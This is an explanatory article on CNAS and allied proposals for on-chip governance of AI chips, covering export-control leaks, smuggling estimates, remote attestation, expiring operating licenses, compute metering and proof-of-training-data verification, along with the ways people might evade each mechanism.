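# CNAS proposals for on-chip governance of AI accelerators

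## CNAS, chip export controls and the parts of a secure chip

On-chip governance means building features into a computer chip that help enforce rules about its use. The chips at issue are AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors made for the large parallel calculations used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centers are the usual example. The United States restricts the export of these chips, above all to China, but has struggled to enforce the restrictions. Since 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, has published a series of papers on how the hardware might help. A suitably equipped chip would let its manufacturer or a government check its location, check what it has computed, or stop it from running without a license.

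CNAS did much of this work with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The series began in early October 2023 with a paper for IAPS. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) surveyed the routes by which banned chips might reach China. Later that month, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS built on the survey in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published by CNAS.

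The central text is CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, which Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers published in January 2024. They called the features "on-chip governance mechanisms". In December 2024, Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri condensed that report and added recommendations in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*. They preferred a broader term, hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM), which they trace to a RAND paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. Grunewald and Fist returned to the subject of chip smuggling in June 2025 with *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy, so strictly speaking these are the proposals of six people, several of whom had posts or fellowships at IAPS.

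### How the controls work, and where they leak

An export control requires a seller to get an export license from the government before shipping a product abroad. The main controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022, when, according to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, the Biden administration announced a policy that blocked Nvidia, AMD and other American designers from selling their high-end AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, uses technical thresholds to decide which chips are covered. One threshold at first was interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data with each other, and Nvidia designed versions for the Chinese market that stayed below it. In October 2023, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, BIS dropped interconnect speed and turned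 to criteria that include total performance and performance density, which is roughly performance relative to the chip's size.

A chip above the thresholds needs a license even if it was made abroad, as long as it contains American components or its maker used American tools or software. CNAS notes that under the October 2023 rules, BIS presumed denial of applications for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS also extended the license requirement to dozens of countries it suspected of diversion, which means moving a legally exported chip to a buyer or country that the license does not cover. It presumed approval for most of those countries.

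All of this happens before the chip is exported. Afterwards, there is little information about where it goes. Nvidia, which holds 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market by Grunewald and Fist's figures, typically sells to companies that assemble servers and then sell them on, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. Exporters check buyers against the Entity List, the BIS blacklist of organizations, but a newly registered shell company will not be on it. Registering a shell company takes a few thousand dollars and a few hours or days, while investigators can take years to expose one.

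Grunewald and Fist describe a case reported by the news outlet The Information. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a local data center so that any Nvidia inspectors would find the chips there. Some weeks later the chips went to China, and nothing built into them prevented the move.

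Exporters had little reason to check where their chips went, and BIS had little capacity to. An exporter faces criminal penalties only for a willful violation, which Grunewald and Fist argue rewards companies for knowing as little as possible about who ends up with their products. BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and an enforcement budget of about $55 million in 2024. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China.

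Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They modeled two routes: shell companies that buy from resellers, and front companies that pose as cloud providers and buy in bulk. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws each uncertain input at random from a plausible range.

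CNAS calls the result an extrapolation from known cases, and it depends heavily on the assumed sales per vendor. Press reports and CNAS's own search of Chinese online marketplaces both pointed to about 70 vendors of banned chips, and the reports implied average sales of some 200 chips per vendor per year. Those figures give a total of 14,000 chips, close to the bottom of the range. The median is ten times higher largely because the model allows the average vendor to sell as many as 1,000 chips a month, based on reports of single orders in the thousands and regular monthly orders in the hundreds. That could well be right, since the biggest sellers have the least need to advertise, but the low end is much better supported than the middle. At the median estimates, smuggled chips would have made up about 10 percent of the computing capacity for AI training that China acquired that year.

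### The case for moving enforcement onto the chip

According to Fist, Burga and Chilukuri, enforcement is leaky and the rules cover whole countries because BIS cannot see who holds a chip after export or what they do with it. CNAS's *The Cloud Can Solve America’s AI Problems* (2023) had already criticized the ban for covering any buyer in China, including those with harmless commercial uses. American firms lose those sales, and foreign firms that want to avoid US rules have a reason to drop American suppliers. If enough of them do, the United States loses the leverage that made the controls possible.

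The burden also grows over time because chips and algorithms improve. Each year, a model with a given dangerous capability needs fewer and less advanced chips, so a control meant to keep that capability out of reach has to cover more hardware. Buyers also continue to use shell companies to get around the controls.

CNAS therefore looked for a form of enforcement that would make narrower rules safe. If BIS could verify from a chip itself that it was still in Vietnam, or if the chip could not join a cluster large enough to train a frontier model, BIS would have less reason to restrict sales to Vietnam as a whole.

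In the October 2023 rule, BIS asked the public to propose "hardware-based technical solutions" that would limit the training of large AI models with worrying capabilities, and said that chips with such features could become exempt from the controls. In July 2024, the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill with a section directing the Commerce Department to report on the feasibility of on-chip mechanisms for export control.

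The argument has a gap because neither step committed anyone to loosening a rule. Better enforcement makes a narrower control possible but doesn't oblige a government to adopt one, and a cautious official could require the new features while keeping the old ban. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri try to close this gap by proposing that the Commerce Department define in advance which security features would shield a chip from new restrictions, so that chipmakers would know what they would gain by adding them.

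### The building blocks

Aarne, Fist and Withers argue that much of the machinery that on-chip governance needs is already in wide use, some of it on the AI chips that Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell. It starts with public-key cryptography, in which the holder of a key pair keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key. To sign a message *m*, the holder uses the private key to compute a signature, *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). Anyone else can then run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which accepts only if the matching private key produced *s* for exactly that message. Changing even one character of the message makes the check fail, and no practical computer can work out the private key from the public one.

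Either a chip or its maker can sign data for the other to verify. When the maker signs code and the chip checks the signature, the maker controls what the chip will run. The January 2024 report's example is the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorized applications.

A chip can give an outsider evidence about itself by producing a signature that the outsider checks. To sign, the chip needs its own private key, which the manufacturer embeds in a protected block called the root of trust. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* points out that as many as ten parties may have access to a chip during packaging, testing and other steps before delivery. Anyone who copied the private key could forge the chip's signature from then on.

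Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. It matters to CNAS because a rule written into firmware can change after the chip is sold. Aarne, Fist and Withers imagine sending out changes to the export regulations as software updates. But an owner who dislikes the rule will try to install firmware without it.

Secure boot defends against unauthorized firmware. When the chip powers on, a small program fixed in the hardware checks the maker's signature on the firmware before letting it run, and the firmware then checks the next layer of software in the same way. If a check fails, the chip does not start normally. An old version of the firmware may have a valid signature and a known flaw, so chips also need rollback protection, a record of the oldest version they will accept. CNAS says Nvidia's recent data center GPUs have both firmware checks and rollback protection,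 though probably not in a form that would withstand an attacker with physical access to the chip.

A security module, a protected part of the chip or the board, does the checking. Aarne told Federal News Network that GPUs already have one. Another example is the Trusted Platform Module in a player's computer, which many multiplayer games now rely on to prevent cheating. A cheat can hide in low-level software underneath the game, and the module helps show whether the computer started up with the correct software. Of the examples in the January 2024 report, this is the closest to export control, because the person with a motive to defeat the protection has physical possession of the machine.

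A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes a common design in which the TEE encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them, so the data stay safe even if an attacker controls the operating system. AI developers use TEEs to spread training across devices and users while keeping code and data private. According to NAND Research (2024), Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with a TEE. TEEs are useful for governance because they can confirm a fact about a computation without exposing the computation, and the chip's owner cannot easily fake the result.

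Remote attestation puts these parts together. It is a signed statement from a chip that lets a distant party verify the chip's identity and the software it runs. During startup the chip computes a hash of each piece of firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if the firmware changes at all, and stores it. A typical exchange then goes as follows:

1. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, so that a recording of an old answer will not do.
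2. The chip combines that number with its stored hashes and signs the whole with its private key.
3. The verifier checks the signature, and checks a certificate in which the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The verifier compares the hashes with those of approved firmware.

Google does something similar to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. NVIDIA offers attestation as a service for its own GPUs, from a single GPU to a worldwide fleet. Unlike Google, which checks machines in its own buildings, an exporter would be checking machines held by a stranger who may have the equipment and money to tamper with them. The January 2024 report acknowledges that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically built for that situation.

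A basic attestation of this kind covers only what the chip is and which firmware it has loaded. The CNAS designs add features that report the chip's location, report its use or limit its use. To report its location, the chip answers signals from servers at known places, and the delay in its answers sets a limit on how far away it can be. To report its use, the chip can, for instance, count the operations in a training run, so that its owner can give a regulator a verifiable total without handing over the model or the data. To limit use, the December 2024 paper suggests capping the number of chips with which a given chip can communicate at high speed, which would leave most applications unaffected but rule out the large clusters that frontier training needs. A stricter version is the operating license, a signed permission that expires and without which the chip stops working.

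A chip that only reports violations will keep computing after it fails a location check in Shenzhen, until an official or company acts. A built-in limit takes effect without anyone intervening, so a fault in the mechanism could also shut down the servers of a customer who has done nothing wrong.

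## The license a chip would need in order to run

In *Secure, Governable Chips*, CNAS proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. In the paper's example architecture, the module checks that the chip has valid, up-to-date firmware and software and, if required, a current operating license. If a check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating.

CNAS offered the architecture as a sketch to prompt further research. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, work out the licensing part in more detail, under the name "offline licensing". Their license is a short signed message that names one chip, carries a serial number and permits a set amount of use. With both sets of checks in place, a chip would start up roughly like this:

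1. The module checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, as in secure boot.
2. The module checks the firmware's version number against its rollback record.
3. The module checks the issuer's signature on the operating license, using a public key in memory that the owner cannot change. A forged license fails.
4. The module compares the device ID in the license with the chip's own, so that a license for one chip is useless in another.
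5. The module checks that the license has a higher serial number than the last one it accepted, so that nobody can use the same license twice.
6. The chip runs, and a meter counts down the permitted use. If the license runs out before a new one arrives, the chip shuts down or continues at reduced capacity.

CNAS says that when someone finds a vulnerability in the firmware, users would have to install the patched version. The version check alone does not ensure this, because a chip without an internet connection cannot detect that a patch exists. One solution is for each new license to state the oldest firmware version it will work with. The owner would then have to install the patch to keep using the chip after its current license expires. A government could use the same method to change the rules for chips it has already allowed to be exported.

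Rohlf (2024), in an essay on the CNAS and RAND proposals, doubts that patching will be straightforward once the chips are in an adversary's hands. He expects a state-level attacker to extract the firmware, reverse engineer it and find its flaws. If every module has the same flaw, one exploit could unlock every chip. The issuer could force updates by withholding new licenses until a chip is patched, but this would protect only chips that nobody has broken into yet, because an attacker who has used the flaw to switch off the license check no longer needs licenses.

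### Who issues the license, and why it expires

In CNAS's proposal, the license key comes from "the manufacturer (or a regulator)". A manufacturer already identifies its chips individually and distributes their firmware, so it could add licenses fairly easily. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip companies could also use such mechanisms for their own commercial interests by enforcing their terms of service, for instance against customers who buy cheaper gaming GPUs and connect them for AI training. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, an essay critical of the idea, predicts that the controls might end up mainly protecting commercial interests.

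A regulator such as BIS has the legal authority, but would have to run a service that customers abroad depend on around the clock. BIS and the manufacturer could also divide the work, with BIS deciding whose licenses should lapse and the manufacturer signing the others. O'Gara and colleagues treat the choice as a policy question and leave it open.

The license has an expiry date because a chip's owner can block messages. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, notes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. A smuggler could block such a signal by unplugging a cable, but with an expiring license they would need a new message to keep the chip running, and only the issuer can sign one.

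An expiring license also doesn't require a permanent network connection. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose delivering licenses on physical media to air-gapped data centers, which are cut off from outside networks. Their purpose is broader than export control. Each chip would get a budget of arithmetic operations, and a regulator or treaty body could halt large training runs by declining to renew that budget.

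Because a license can be carried into an air-gapped building, a dishonest customer could also send one to another country. If the roughly 2,400 H100s that went to China through Malaysia had needed monthly licenses, the shell company that bought them could have requested one for each chip and emailed the files to the new owner. The licenses would have passed every check in the module because they would have been genuine and matched the chips.

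An operating license enforces a decision that someone has already made on other evidence. In CNAS's examples, the issuer stops renewing a license when it finds that an owner acquired the chip in violation of an export agreement, or when a user refuses a legally required verification. CNAS adds that the mechanisms would need a way to track who owns each chip and, where required, some form of inspection. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, which proposes tightening controls only for less secure chips, likewise uses location checks to detect smuggling and licenses to limit what a smuggled chip can do.

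### How often to renew

Suppose that every license lasts *T* days and the owner renews it on the day it expires. Someone steals the chip *t* days after the last renewal, and the issuer learns of the theft at once. The chip then runs for another *T* − *t* days, which can never be more than *T*. If thefts fall evenly across the period, the average is *T*/2. Shorter periods make a stolen chip less useful, but they also mean more renewals and more damage when the issuer's service goes down. For a fleet of 100,000 chips with evenly staggered renewal dates, the figures are:

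| Renewal period | Longest run after theft | Average run after theft | Renewals a year | Chips stopped by a two-day issuer outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 0.4 million | 2,200 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 1.2 million | 6,700 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 5.2 million | 28,600 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 36.5 million | 100,000 |

A single computer could sign 1.2 million licenses a year, or one every 26 seconds. Getting each license to the right chip on time is harder. If one renewal in 10,000 goes wrong, monthly renewal would stop about 120 chips a year and daily renewal about 3,650. Large training runs use thousands of chips together, so a few missing licenses could interrupt work on many chips with valid licenses. O'Gara and colleagues list how to check licenses across hundreds of thousands of chips, and how much use each license should allow, among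 the questions that still need research.

Owners can protect against outages by renewing early. If an owner still renews every 30 days but each license lasts 37, the issuer can be offline for a week without stopping the owner's chips. A stolen chip also gets the extra week, so it can run for up to 37 days after the theft, and for 22 on average.

The table assumes that the issuer discovers the theft immediately. If discovery takes *D* days, the issuer keeps renewing the license until then, and the average run becomes *D* + *T*/2. Investigators can take years to expose a shell company. With a delay of one year, a diverted chip runs for about 380 days on average under monthly renewal and about 369 under weekly renewal. The issuer would have to process more than four times as many renewals to shorten the run by eleven and a half days. When detection is that slow, shortening the license period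 has little effect, and the money is better spent on finding diverted chips sooner.

A license with an expiry date requires a clock that the owner cannot reset and that keeps time while the chip has no power. O'Gara and colleagues describe alternatives, including metering energy use, data transfers or clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. In an earlier proposal, Petrie favored clock cycles because they are fairly easy to track, harder to tamper with and a good proxy for the number of operations in a training run. A license for 30 days' worth of cycles lasts 60 days if the owner switches the chip off half the time. A smuggler could therefore keep using a chip for longer than under an expiry date, but the license would limit the total computation about as well.

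### What current chips already have

According to CNAS, current AI chips have some but not all components of the architecture. Nvidia's GPUs, for example, have firmware checks and rollback protection. A WIRED article that Fist (2024) excerpted for CNAS describes a November 2023 demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity, and the startup Mithril Security. They showed how the security module of an Intel processor could help prevent unauthorized use of an AI model, whereas CNAS wants to restrict use of the processor itself.

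Licenses for hardware also exist. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licenses to unlock functions of a chip they already own. In its December 2024 paper, CNAS presented Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as a highly reliable example that admits only legitimate firmware and operating systems and so helps deter theft. Rohlf accepts that the Secure Enclave has largely held up, but he argues that the comparison makes the proposal look stronger than it is, because anyone trying to get around an export control would invest far more than people who break into iPhones. The same objection could apply to the Intel comparison, since someone who breaks Intel's lock gains a feature they could have bought.

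AI chips lack a secure link between a license and the chip's ability to run. The link would have to resist tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip. CNAS thinks chipmakers could fill most of the gaps with moderate effort by extending existing functions, and that physical security is the hard part. It estimates that the work would take leading firms between 18 months and four years. That period starts only when the firms decide to do the work.

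As an interim step, CNAS suggests using firmware updates to put an early version of the operating license on exported chips and tie it to the terms of the export license. It presents this as an extra precaution for exports already planned to places with a high risk of diversion. Petrie has developed a firmware design of this kind and considers it the fastest way to deploy an off-switch backed by hardware, but he concedes that a sophisticated physical attack on a single point could defeat it.

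### Thousands of locks in place of one

Petrie's 2025 design avoids a single point of failure by placing thousands of small "security blocks" among a chip's computing circuits. Each block performs a simple but necessary operation, such as part of an addition or routing data left or right, and stops when its authorization runs out. An attacker who disables one block gains nothing, because the others still block their parts of the computation.

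Each block gets its own authorization. The block generates a nonce, a random number used only once, which the chip passes to the authorizer, probably through the owner. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuitry, then adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and when it reaches zero, the block halts the operation it controls.

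The blocks would take up little of the chip. Petrie estimates that each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The number of blocks matters because an attacker has to bypass all of them. Suppose an attacker has a technique that bypasses a single block 99.9 percent of the time. To bypass 10,000 blocks on the same chip, the technique has to work 10,000 times in a row, and the chance of that is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

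This calculation holds only if the blocks fail independently, and under some attacks they would not. If the blocks are copies of one circuit and that circuit has a logical error, an attack that exploits the error would work on every block of every chip. Petrie proposes mixing several designs on each chip, with different cryptographic methods and, in some blocks, no cryptography. An attacker might also find a way to run useful work through parts of the chip that no block controls. To prevent this, Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout to confirm that several blocks control each path.

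The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a thief who unplugs a chip to carry it away loses whatever allowance was left. The stolen chip needs a new license before it can run at all, instead of running for another *T*/2 days. The same rule makes honest customers more dependent on the authorizer. After a power cut, a data center could not restart its chips until the authorizer had issued new licenses, whereas a module that stores a dated license could start up again on its own.

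The number of licenses also grows with the number of blocks per chip and the frequency of renewal. Petrie calculates that a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licenses per block per day, would need two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. The fleet of 100,000 chips in the table would need 200 million a day, compared with 1.2 million a year with one module and monthly renewal. Each chip would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces per round. Petrie acknowledges that this may worry operators of air-gapped data centers, which are designed to keep data from leaving, because the nonces look like random data.

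The design is still only a proposal. Petrie estimates the size of the blocks from published circuits and reports no chip that contains them. He thinks thousands of extra blocks could complicate the physical design, and that a flaw in them could block legitimate use. Chip designers would have to cooperate, and outsiders would have to examine the design, the manufacturing and the handling of keys before they could trust the result. New hardware also takes years to design, and even longer to replace the chips already in use. The redundancy makes sense as a defense against someone attacking chips one at a time with laboratory equipment, but no test has yet shown how well it would work.

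### If the issuer fails or refuses

Spreading the lock through the chip does not protect the key that signs the licenses. An attacker who steals a copy of that key can sign as many licenses as he likes, and no lock on the chip will stop him. If someone destroys every copy, nobody can sign licenses, and the chips stop for good. Petrie describes both dangers and suggests defenses, including specialized hardware for storing keys, encrypted backups in several places, and different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft exposes only one batch.

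The public key is permanent, so an owner cannot replace it with his own and sign his own licenses. This also makes it harder to recover from a theft of the private key, because the issuer cannot replace the public key either. Each backup of the private key protects against loss but gives a thief another target.

Requiring several signatures can ease that conflict. Suppose five parties each hold a key, any three can issue a license, and each key has a 1 percent chance of being unavailable when a chip needs it. Renewals would stop only if at least three keys were unavailable at once, which has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. If all five parties had to sign, the chance of a stoppage would be almost 5 percent. If each key also has a 1 percent chance of being stolen, the chance that thieves could issue licenses is about 1 in 100,000 under the three-of-five rule, and almost 5 percent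 if any single key is enough. These figures assume that the parties fail independently, which would not be true of five offices of the same company or government.

Multiple signatures do not help a customer when a network failure cuts off access to all the signers. Petrie would make licenses valid for days and arrange other ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. A gentler approach is to let an unlicensed chip keep some functions. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), suggest always allowing a basic set of safe actions. O'Gara and colleagues describe limiting one capability, such as memory transfers, while leaving the others intact.

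With a reduced mode like this, an outage at the issuer could stop a frontier training run without also stopping a hospital's software. But diverted chips would always keep some value, which weakens the deterrent to smuggling. That tradeoff seems worthwhile if the main concern is large training runs, but less so if the aim is to deny a particular buyer any use of the chip.

An issuer could also choose not to renew a customer's license. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* objects that third parties could remotely shut down chips and the AI systems running on them. This is a fair description, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the CNAS report, also call a license required for general use "effectively a remote off-switch". A company that builds its business on such chips depends on the issuer's willingness to renew for as long as it owns them. If licenses last a month,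 the company has at most a month to find replacements once the issuer stops renewing.

CNAS replies that on-chip governance needs no secret monitoring and no insecure back door. This holds for the license key, which lets its holder grant or withhold permission but gives no access to the customer's data or models. A thief who copied the key could not shut down anyone's chips either, because the rightful issuer could still renew their licenses. Someone who stole the key that signs firmware could do much more, because the modules would accept the thief's code as genuine and a system of forced updates would help distribute it.

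Neither point protects a customer against the rightful issuer, so the proposals would also limit who can decide and what they can decide about. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues contrast discretionary licenses with uniform rules, which make it hard for whoever sets them to exert arbitrary power over a particular user. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* goes further and proposes that several parties jointly set and update the rules through a cryptographically secure process. In FlexHEG designs, a secure processor works alongside the AI chip and enforces the agreed restrictions, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

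The effect of sharing the licensing decision depends on how many parties must agree. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that begin a frontier training run only after all parties have approved it, which gives each of them a veto. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues mention the opposite arrangement, in which a license from any one of several governments is enough. A buyer in Malaysia would be much safer from an American shutdown if the Malaysian government could renew the license on its own. But then the United States could not be sure of stopping a chip that had gone from Malaysia to China, which was the reason for having the license. An American issuer can promise to use its power sparingly and state in advance its grounds for refusing a renewal, but it cannot give up that power and still enforce the export control.

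## Proving what a chip has computed

A regulator that can refuse to renew a license still needs to find out what a chip has computed. CNAS's January 2024 report proposes "verification", in which a chip's user makes a claim about how they are using it and another party checks the claim. The claim could be about the total computation in a training run or the dataset used. A trusted execution environment (TEE) produces the evidence, so the user cannot easily falsify it and does not have to hand over the code or the data.

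The report's main example came from Executive Order 14110, then in force, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to tell the federal government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations, and American cloud providers to report runs of that size by foreign customers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the European Union's AI Act still places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both rules relied on developers' own figures. Neither government set up an independent technical way to check them.

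### From the meter to the verifier

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. The chips average 40 percent of that rate, because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The time needed to reach the American threshold is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

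With 100,000 chips, a number that O'Gara and colleagues consider typical of frontier developers, the same run takes 29 days. To prove the total, the developer needs a count from every chip. Based on their account of the measurement and signing, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Before the run, each chip generates a key pair and the developer gives the public keys to the verifier.
2. During the run, a meter on each chip counts operations, or something that stands in for them, such as clock cycles.
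3. The TEE collects the count, so that software under the developer's control cannot change it.
4. The chip signs the count with its private key.
5. The developer gathers the signed counts from all 10,000 chips and adds them up.
6. The verifier checks each signature against the list of public keys, and then checks the sum.

Each chip in the example would report about 10^22 operations. The verifier would learn how much work the chips did but nothing about the model.

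A meter can easily count clock cycles, but cycles also pass while a chip waits for data. If the verifier assumes that every cycle does the maximum amount of work, a run at 40 percent utilization will look two and a half times as large as it is, and the developer would appear to cross the threshold after 116 days instead of 290. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power use, but they were built for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest basis for metering when the chip's owner has a reason to cheat.

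Adding up the counts is also hard because the verifier has to know that the chips worked together. CNAS's December 2024 paper lists extending TEEs from single chips to clusters as work still to be done. The H100 can encrypt traffic between a GPU and the rest of its server, but O'Gara and colleagues think the direct links between GPUs would need encryption as well.

### Missing chips and divided runs

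A valid signature shows that a particular chip did the work in the report, but not whether other chips took part. A developer can therefore hide a run's true size by leaving chips out of the report, which is easiest for runs just over the threshold. Leaving out 10 percent of the chips is enough to bring a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations below the threshold. For a run twice the size of the threshold, the developer would have to leave out more than half.

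O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the traffic between chips and controlling who receives the keys. A chip without a key could not join the cluster, so the list of keys would also be a list of the chips involved. The scheme is vulnerable because training can work across two clusters that exchange very little data. Each cluster can process its own share of the examples and send the other only its averaged gradients, which are the corrections to the model's weights. If a few tampered chips passed these gradients between the clusters, the developer could report two separate clusters while training one model. Better methods of decentralized training would make this evasion easier.

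In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that firmware on each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would choose chips at random and ask for a transcript that explains each snapshot. If an owner has 100,000 registered chips and uses 10,000 of them for a secret run, a random sample of 30 has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of those chips (1 − 0.9^30). Using only 1,000 chips would make the run harder to find, but the run would then take almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations.

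Sampling only works on chips that inspectors know about. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. Smuggling adds to the chips that are hard to find. Grunewald and Fist's lowest estimate for 2024 is 10,000 smuggled chips, and their median estimate is 140,000. Smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, but if one buyer held them all and they were as fast as the chips in the example, 10,000 would be enough for the 290-day run, and 140,000 would be enough to finish it in three weeks.

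A developer could also split a run in two by saving the weights after 145 days, ending the run and starting a "new" one from those weights. Each run would use 5 × 10^25 operations, and every signature would be valid. To prevent this, the rule must also count the operations used to produce the starting weights. Each report could include a hash of the weights at the start and end of the run, so a verifier could link the two halves. But changing a single weight in between would break the link, so the verifier would also need proof that a supposedly fresh run began from random weights.

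O'Gara and colleagues mention a simpler version, in which the developer spreads the work across several data centers or cloud companies. Each company sees a run below the threshold, and only someone who can combine their records sees the total.

### Checking the data

For claims about data, CNAS points to a protocol called proof of training data. Its example is another part of the executive order, covering models trained on biological sequence data with more than a certain amount of computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a "Prover" who has trained a model and a "Verifier" who wants to know what data was used. A good protocol should almost always accept a truthful report from the Prover and reject one that names a different dataset.

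The Prover gives the Verifier a transcript containing the training data in the order it was used, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers already save during training. The Verifier could repeat the whole run and compare the results, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

Repeating a few segments takes less computation than repeating the whole training run. The Verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data that the Prover reports for the next segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two will never match exactly, because small variations in the hardware change the arithmetic. The Verifier therefore accepts a difference that is small relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

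Choi and colleagues also found a test that is cheap enough to use on every segment. Models do unusually well on examples they have just seen. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the degree of memorization is:

M(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on *d*

Loss measures how badly the model predicts, so a high value of M means the model predicts *d* better than comparable unseen text. In experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, average memorization of a segment peaked at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it, then faded. A missing peak suggests the Prover invented the checkpoint or trained on something else.

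The Verifier can use the same effect to estimate how much data the Prover skipped. It measures how much memorization rose between two checkpoints for each of a set of unseen examples, and finds the value that 10 percent of them fall below. If the Prover skipped a whole segment, about 10 percent of the segment's examples should fall below that value too. If only 2 percent do, the Prover skipped at most about a fifth of the segment.

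A dishonest Prover could also work backwards from the finished model by choosing convenient starting weights or inventing data that push the weights towards that result. The protocol makes this harder by having the Prover commit in advance to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. This would also help expose a divided run, because the second half starts from trained weights that the seed could not have produced.

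These checks can add as little as 1.3 percent to the original run's computation. They caught every published attack that could work at scale against an earlier, less demanding protocol. But Choi and colleagues give no mathematical guarantee, and they expect the Verifier to miss changes that affect only a few examples.

The memorization test looks only at examples that the Prover has reported, so the Verifier would have to retrain parts of the run to find a secret dataset mixed in with the rest. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the Prover added secret data to ten of them. If the Verifier retrained ten segments at random, it would have only about a 10 percent chance of including one with secret data. To have a 95 percent chance, it would have to retrain about a quarter of the run. The protocol can therefore give good evidence that a model learned from most of the reported data, but much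 weaker evidence that the developer used nothing else. That is a serious limit for a regulator trying to enforce a rule against a small body of weapons data.

The protocol also assumes that the Verifier may see the training data and the weights, while CNAS promises that the user will not have to reveal them. Running the Verifier's tests inside a TEE could resolve this conflict, and work from 2026 has moved in this direction. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system in which a company fine-tunes a model at full speed on ordinary hardware and records hashes of intermediate results. The customer can later have a TEE recompute randomly chosen parts. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) takes a similar approach to checking that training protects the privacy of people in the data. Most TEEs in wide use are on CPUs, which are too slow to train a large model, so a GPU does the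 training and the TEE rechecks samples of it.

With this method, a developer would not need a new TEE on every AI chip. But both systems check only work that the provider has declared, so they would miss undeclared chips. The verifier must also trust the TEE itself. *OVIG* (2026), which checks training by comparing gradients, calls hardware attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary".

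### Flexible guarantees

In the FlexHEG designs, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", a separate "guarantee processor" would do the measuring. Ansari describes this processor as sharing a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitoring every instruction and data transfer that enters or leaves the chip. It could therefore count operations across a cluster without counting any twice. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the technical volume of the flexHEG report, uses this task as a worked example. Because the rules would be in updatable software, one design could serve several purposes. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* lists limits on the number of operations in a training run and the size of the dataset, and private checks that a developer has not used certain kinds of data.

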